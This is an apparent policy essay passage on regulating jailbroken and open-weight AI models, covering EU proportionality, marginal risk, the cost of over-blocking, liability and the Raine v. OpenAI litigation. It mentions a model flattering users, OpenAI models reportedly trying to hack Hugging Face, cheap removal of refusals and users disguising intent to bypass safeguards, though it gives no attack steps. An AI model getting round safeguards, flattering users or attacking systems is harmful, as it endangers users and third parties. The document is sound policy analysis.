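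A regulator assessing an open release could give more credit for filtering training data than for refusal training. To do so, it would need more information than companies now give. Several leading developers have said that they filter their data, but when O'Brien and colleagues looked in 2025, none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result.

### Hosts and companies that alter models

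Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Most users instead send their requests to a hosting company, which can run classifiers, keep logs and close accounts just as a developer can.

At present, hosts have little reason to apply safeguards. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment set off no safeguards at any provider it used, including Z.ai. Kimi K3's licence requires some large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, but the licence's conditions are commercial. A law could require hosts to apply basic safeguards to any model above a certain capability level. It would not reach attackers who run models on their own hardware or use a host abroad, but it would make the cheapest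 option less convenient.

Export controls could reach some of the same companies. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of a model, but only at the right chokepoints. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June would not affect copies already downloaded.

The EU AI Act exempts providers of openly licensed general-purpose models from preparing certain technical documents for the AI Office and for companies that build on their models. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers have the same Article 55 duties whether or not the weights are public. Providers can carry out the duties that apply before release as they would for a closed model. After release, they may not hear about an incident unless someone tells them, and an order to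 withdraw the model would not delete existing copies.

The Act is weaker on people who alter a model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone could strip out the safeguards and publish the result without taking on a provider's duties. A rule based on how the modification affects the safeguards would close this gap better than one based on computing.

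### Strengthening the targets

Some protection doesn't depend on controlling the model. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before open models can exploit them. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to install, and delivering them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days for an attack. Fixing flaws this way also protects against criminals who don't use AI, though it depends on millions of organisations installing updates promptly.

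### For and against open release

Open weights have benefits that a hosted model cannot fully match. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patient records there. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, as UK AISI's transparency team does. Users cannot suddenly lose the model because of a company's or government's decision, as Fable 5's users did in June. Open-weight models can also be used for defense. Hugging Face used them to help fend off OpenAI's models when they tried to hack into the company in July, according to The Decoder.

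There is also a commercial argument for releasing weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the default source of open-weight models worldwide and proposes a legal safe harbour for American ones. If American developers don't release their weights, potential customers may build on a Chinese model instead, over which American regulators have less influence.

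Open models also reduce the value of safeguards on closed ones, but only for abilities that open models already have. If GLM-5.3 will help with a task, blocking that task in Claude inconveniences honest users and barely slows an attacker. For the most advanced abilities, a closed model's safeguards still give defenders the months they need.

The main argument against open release is that a company can't take back a dangerous model once it has published the weights. By contrast, a company can relax a classifier that blocks too much, as Anthropic did with its biology filter three weeks later. This justifies more testing and a longer delay for a model that would give the public a dangerous ability for the first time, but not for every small open model. One country also can't enforce such a delay for everyone, since a model published in Beijing is available in London within minutes. The United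 States and China would both have to agree to hold back the most dangerous releases.

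## Are these measures proportionate?

Every measure described so far imposes a burden. Testing costs money and delays releases, reports take up staff time, and a withdrawal takes a product away from people who were using it lawfully. A measure is proportionate if its benefits justify these burdens. Much of the disagreement is about how much more harm attackers can do with a jailbreak than without one, and which company should have prevented it.

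### The test in EU law

EU law requires the authorities that apply the AI Act to act proportionately. The usual wording of the test comes from the Court of Justice's judgment in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990). An authority may prohibit an economic activity only if the ban is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. If several measures would work, it must choose the "least onerous", and the measure's disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

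For example, a city that wants quieter nights could not close every bar if a midnight limit on music would work just as well. Even if only closing the bars would work, the owners' losses might outweigh the benefit of quieter nights.

Judges have tended to apply the last step leniently. Critics have complained since the 1990s that the court neglects it and leaves EU institutions wide discretion, according to *Principle of Proportionality* in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law. A developer challenging the AI Office would therefore probably do better to argue that a milder measure would work equally well than to argue that the burden was too heavy.

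### Testing, reporting and withdrawal

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the proportionality test to the evaluations that Europe requires of the most advanced models. Several of the researchers work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. They consider an evaluation suitable if it is realistic, rigorous, tied to a specific risk and sensitive enough to detect changes in the model. They consider it necessary if no less burdensome evaluation would reveal as much. The burden includes money, computing resources, staff time and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model.

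One example is an attacker who uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. A cheap test called HonestCyberEval shows the model the pieces of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but one that succeeds may have done so only because of the hints. BountyBench and CyberGym are more realistic tests but more expensive. A regulator could require the cheap test first and the others only if the result is worrying.

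Regulators could test safeguards in the same order, although the opposite result would be conclusive. If well-known jailbreaks work, the developer needs to fix the safeguards, and having experts search for new jailbreaks becomes worthwhile only once the known ones fail. A rule requiring 1,000 hours of expert attacks on every model would be hard to justify for a model that an automated search can jailbreak for $58.

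Mougan and colleagues concede that there is no agreed way to measure how informative an evaluation is, so the final choice still takes judgement. They also point out that EU law requires regulators to follow the precautionary principle, which favours testing until they are adequately confident about the risk.

A narrow reporting duty, such as one covering confirmed universal jailbreaks, is fairly easy to justify as proportionate. Writing up a jailbreak of this kind might take a few days of staff time, and other developers could learn from the report that their models have the same weakness. A duty to report every jailbroken conversation would probably be disproportionate, because officials would learn nearly as much from a single report per technique.

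Withdrawal is harder to justify. An authority would have to show that the milder steps on CNAS's scale, such as repairs, would achieve less, and that the extra benefit of withdrawal outweighed its disadvantages. The American order of June 2026 did not have to meet the EU test, but it would have been open to serious challenge under that test, since the Commerce Department allowed access for selected organisations two weeks later.

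### Counting only the added harm

Marginal risk is the harm that a model adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made it the centre of a method for judging open-weight models. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, and its steps are roughly these:

1. The harm that a restriction prevents is what justifies it.
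2. A restriction prevents only harm that would not have happened anyway.
3. Attackers who lose one source of help will turn to another if it is about as good and as cheap.
4. Restricting help that attackers can easily get elsewhere therefore prevents little harm and cannot justify a large cost.

The first premise has exceptions. For example, a country may ban AI-generated images of child abuse whether or not other tools can produce them. The second premise is hard to dispute. Most disagreement is about the third, which concerns how attackers behave.

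Kapoor and colleagues note that people could get accurate information about dangerous pathogens from the internet as well as from language models. They cite two studies from early 2024 in which access to a model did not help significantly more than internet access. But a web page does not answer follow-up questions or correct a reader's mistakes, and a poorly trained attacker might give up without that help. Information therefore counts as available elsewhere only if the same person could get it with about the same effort.

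To make such claims testable, the paper lists six questions to answer about any threat: who would carry it out and how, how large the risk already is, what defences exist, what evidence there is of added risk, how easily new defences could reduce that added risk, and what the analysis assumes. Only one of the seven earlier studies it reviews answered all six fully.

The team then tried the method on two threats. It rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use models too. It rated the added risk from sexual images of real people as considerable, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and victims had few good defences.

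The low 2024 rating was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By October 2026, an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks within two days. The rating is therefore a poor guide to today's models, although the method behind it remains useful.

The paper also acknowledges that its method does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover unforeseen dangers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations do not systematically make the basic comparison between models and existing tools.

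### When each small increase looks acceptable

The result also depends on what the assessor compares the model with. As with severity grades, a baseline that rises with each release can hide growth in total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use.

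Suppose each new model raises the expected damage from AI-assisted attacks by 5% over the previous one. No single release looks alarming, but after 15 releases the expected damage has slightly more than doubled (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

A similar problem arises when several companies create the same danger at once. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* objects that the concept of marginal risk excuses unacceptable risks, and the discussion includes an example with three developers. If each has an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%. Without one of the developers it would still be 96%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. If each developer's chance were 1%, each would add nearly the full percentage point. The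 example is therefore a serious objection only where the total risk is already high.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

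That paper still prefers using marginal risk for threats that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, as long as assessors measure the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is stricter about open-weight models and rejects comparing a new release only with the developer's previous one.

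Regulators could satisfy both by using a fixed baseline alongside the moving one, as suggested earlier for severity grades. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to set such a baseline. Analysts use historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice to estimate what the risk would be without language models, then estimate how much the models add. This is easier for common crimes such as fraud than for biological attacks, which have few precedents.

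### A break-even calculation

Suppose, with invented figures, that withdrawing a model would cost $200 million and that a jailbreak could lead to a loss of $10 billion. The withdrawal pays for itself only if

(reduction in the probability of the loss) × $10 billion ≥ $200 million

so it has to lower the probability by at least 0.02, or 2 percentage points. Lowering it from 5% to 3% just breaks even. Lowering it from 1% to zero does not, even though this removes the danger completely.

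Withdrawing a model may only slightly reduce the probability of a harmful attack if attackers can switch to another model. If a withdrawal costs $200 million and lowers the probability of a $10 billion loss from 5% to 4%, it prevents an expected loss of $100 million, half of what it costs.

A withdrawal that passes this test may still be the wrong choice if something cheaper works nearly as well:

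| Response | Cost | Remaining probability of the loss | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 5% | $500 million | $500 million |
| Retrain a classifier | $20 million | 2% | $200 million | $220 million |
| Withdraw the model | $200 million | 1% | $100 million | $300 million |

Here, withdrawing the model lowers the probability by 4 percentage points, twice the reduction needed to break even. Retraining is still better overall, because withdrawal would cost $180 million more and prevent only $100 million more in expected losses. This comparison belongs to the last step of the EU test because retraining, the milder measure, is slightly less effective.

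In practice, nobody can estimate the probability of a rare disaster to within 2 percentage points. The calculation is still useful because it shows what someone who supports a withdrawal has to believe. It also shows that the larger the potential loss, the smaller the reduction in probability needed to justify a withdrawal. If a biological attack could do $1 trillion of damage, a reduction of 0.02 percentage points would be enough, and officials might reasonably act on much weaker evidence.

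### What over-blocking costs

The burden of a safeguard includes the harmless work it blocks. Security professionals bear much of this burden because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, searching for software flaws is not always misuse.

Filters can also make some research impossible. The same paper mentions a 2022 study that simulated human behavior, including toxic speech. The study needed a model without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the toxic speech.

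There is no good public estimate of the total cost, but even brief interruptions could be expensive. If 20,000 security specialists each lost two hours a week to blocked requests, and their time was worth $100 an hour, the loss would be $4 million a week, or $208 million a year, slightly more than the withdrawal in the example above. This excludes any damage from flaws they would otherwise have repaired.

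Over-blocking may also slow defenders more than attackers. An employee who must follow the developer's terms will usually accept a refusal, while a criminal can try a jailbreak or switch to an open-weight model. Access programmes for verified users reduce this problem for large organisations, but a student or freelance researcher may not qualify.

### Which developers should have duties

Lawmakers usually exempt most developers from the strictest duties, and they have several ways to decide who remains covered:

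| Threshold | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | The developer can calculate it before release | An efficiently trained model can be dangerous below the limit |
| Revenue | It spares companies that can least afford the cost | A small company's model can do as much harm as a large one's |
| Measured ability | It is the closest of the three to the danger itself | Someone has to test the model to learn whether the duty applies |

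Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil) that policymakers had no meaningful basis for a computing threshold and seemed to have chosen 10^26 calculations "rather arbitrarily". California combines that threshold with a revenue limit, which protects small companies but does not address the weakness in the table's first row.

Capability is a better guide than computing power, but it does not show how easily a user can jailbreak the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly warns that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal. Lawmakers could use computing power to decide who must run a cheap first test, then use the results to decide who must do more.

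Testing is a real burden for small companies because a test costs about the same whatever the developer's size. At $520 an hour, the rate Anthropic once calculated for its bounty, 1,000 hours of expert attacks would cost $520,000. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would cost around $6 million at the cloud prices of early 2024. The test would add almost 9% to that, but only about 0.1% to the cost of a $500 million training run. These figures leave out paperwork, repairs and the cost of a delayed release, which could easily be larger.

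Mougan and colleagues say that regulators should weigh the burden against the provider's size and consider how much the provider caused its own difficulties. For example, a company that announces a launch date before testing its model has little reason to blame the test for the delay.

An attack does the same damage whether the model used in it came from a large company or a small one. If a small developer's model is dangerous, making testing cheaper would be better than waiving it. A public body such as UK AISI could run the standard tests at its own expense, so that the developer pays mainly for fixing the flaws they find.

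### The charge of regulatory capture

Large companies can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than small ones, so critics suspect them of supporting rules that keep competitors out. *Regulating Large Language Models* (Friedl and Nicholas, 2024) summarises a July 2023 discussion among 27 scholars and digital rights advocates, several of whom suspected that established companies were trying to raise regulatory costs for this purpose. Sacks voiced a similar suspicion when attacking Amodei's plan in November 2026.

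One reply to this accusation is that the main duties usually fall on the largest developers. A newcomer with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from most of California's requirements, so the law gives it a slight advantage over Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's leaked bill also doesn't fit the accusation well, because safety advocates thought it required too little.

Companies that help draft a standard may be able to choose requirements that suit their own products. For instance, a company that runs its model on its own servers could comply with a duty to monitor every user, but a developer of open-weight models could not, however harmless its model was.

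Regulators can assess a rule by asking whether each duty reduces a specific risk and whether a small or open-weight developer can meet it. This is a more direct test than looking at a company's motive for supporting the rule, which doesn't show whether the rule protects the public. Driving out competitors would also weaken security, because more products would depend on the same few models and a single universal jailbreak could affect them all.

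### Developers, deployers and targets

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" safety, which concerns the model itself, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a system in its setting, such as a chatbot that a bank builds on the model. Engineers traditionally assess downstream safety. For instance, they judge a self-driving car on particular roads, speeds and weather conditions.

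Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a model is safe usually depends on the setting in which it is used. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful web page. The email may contain only a reminder of a deadline and a request to click a link. The model that writes it is not shown the page, so it cannot distinguish the request from ordinary office work and could prevent all phishing only by refusing to write emails.

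Some researchers conclude that defences against misuse should mostly lie outside the model, where attackers use its output. For example, email scanners and lists of known harmful addresses stop phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

This argument is about misuse that requires no jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor describe jailbreaks as potentially fixable and accept that models should refuse some requests, such as those for child sexual abuse material. They also say their reasoning applies less strongly to prompt injection. Their argument is therefore a good reason for developers not to rely on refusals alone, but not a reason to stop maintaining them.

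*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. Narayanan and Kapoor refer to a legal idea that helps with the choice, the "least cost avoider" principle, which gives a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Applied to adversarial attacks, it would divide the work roughly as follows:

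- **Developers** can retrain the model and link suspicious accounts across many products.
- **Hosts** can watch for misuse even of open-weight models, and Narayanan and Kapoor would require all of them to meet standards for monitoring and reporting it.
- **Deployers** know what their customers normally ask for and decide what an agent may do. A bank can stop its chatbot from making payments even if the developer cannot stop every prompt injection.
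- **Possible targets** can install security updates and filter their email.

Deployers can do their share only if they know what the developer has already done. Kapoor and colleagues found that the division of responsibility for open-weight models was unclear, and recommended that developers state which protections they have built in and which they leave to others. Businesses could then compare these statements before choosing a model and bargain for better protection.

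The principle does not settle who should pay. A hospital may be the only organisation that can update its own computers, but it earns nothing from the chatbot that makes attacks easier. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society. They think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of it, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but see no legal way to make them do so.

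### Liability when a user gets past the safeguards

Courts may settle part of this division. *Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known case in which a developer has blamed a user for getting around its safeguards. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after using ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product even without carelessness.

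OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death and had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. In the filing, quoted by the news site Futurism, OpenAI blamed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The company also argued that Raine had broken its terms of service by using ChatGPT while underage.

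According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers said that Raine had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards. The family blames the company for releasing GPT-4o, the model he used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted his chats selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts.

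If OpenAI's account is right, Raine's actions count as a jailbreak, but he was a vulnerable teenager, not an attacker trying to harm others. The figure of 100 warnings supports both sides, since it suggests that the safeguards often worked but also that the conversations continued even though the system repeatedly detected signs of danger.

The case is now part of a much larger group. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to be coordinated. Five of the eight cases described in the motion for coordination involve wrongful death claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By July there were about two dozen lawsuits. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported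 that the number could soon reach 50 or more and the litigation could last years.

In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). There is no known ruling yet on OpenAI's argument that Raine bypassed its safeguards. Courts also haven't settled whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, or whether Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers a chatbot's answers.

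The argument about misuse would be weaker if the victim were someone other than the user. A court can reduce the damages of someone who contributed to their own injury, but a bystander did nothing wrong. The dispute then depends on what the company could have foreseen and prevented. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

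Developers will find it hard to argue that jailbreaks in general are unforeseeable, since they pay people to find them. The argument is stronger when a user combines several unknown techniques to get past strong safeguards. If any bypass ended a developer's liability, it could protect itself with a filter that anyone can get around. But holding it liable after every bypass would give it a strong reason to block whole subjects, which would hurt the researchers and security staff described above.

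A court could avoid both results by considering how difficult the bypass was, whether the developer already knew of the technique and how it responded to warning signs. A developer whose safeguards failed against a jailbreak posted online months earlier would have a weak defence. Its defence would be stronger if an expert had needed weeks to find a new jailbreak and the developer had closed the account as soon as it noticed.

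Some legal claims do not depend on whether the user bypassed a safeguard. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. A user's misuse is a poor defence against that accusation, because it concerns what the company told the public about its product.
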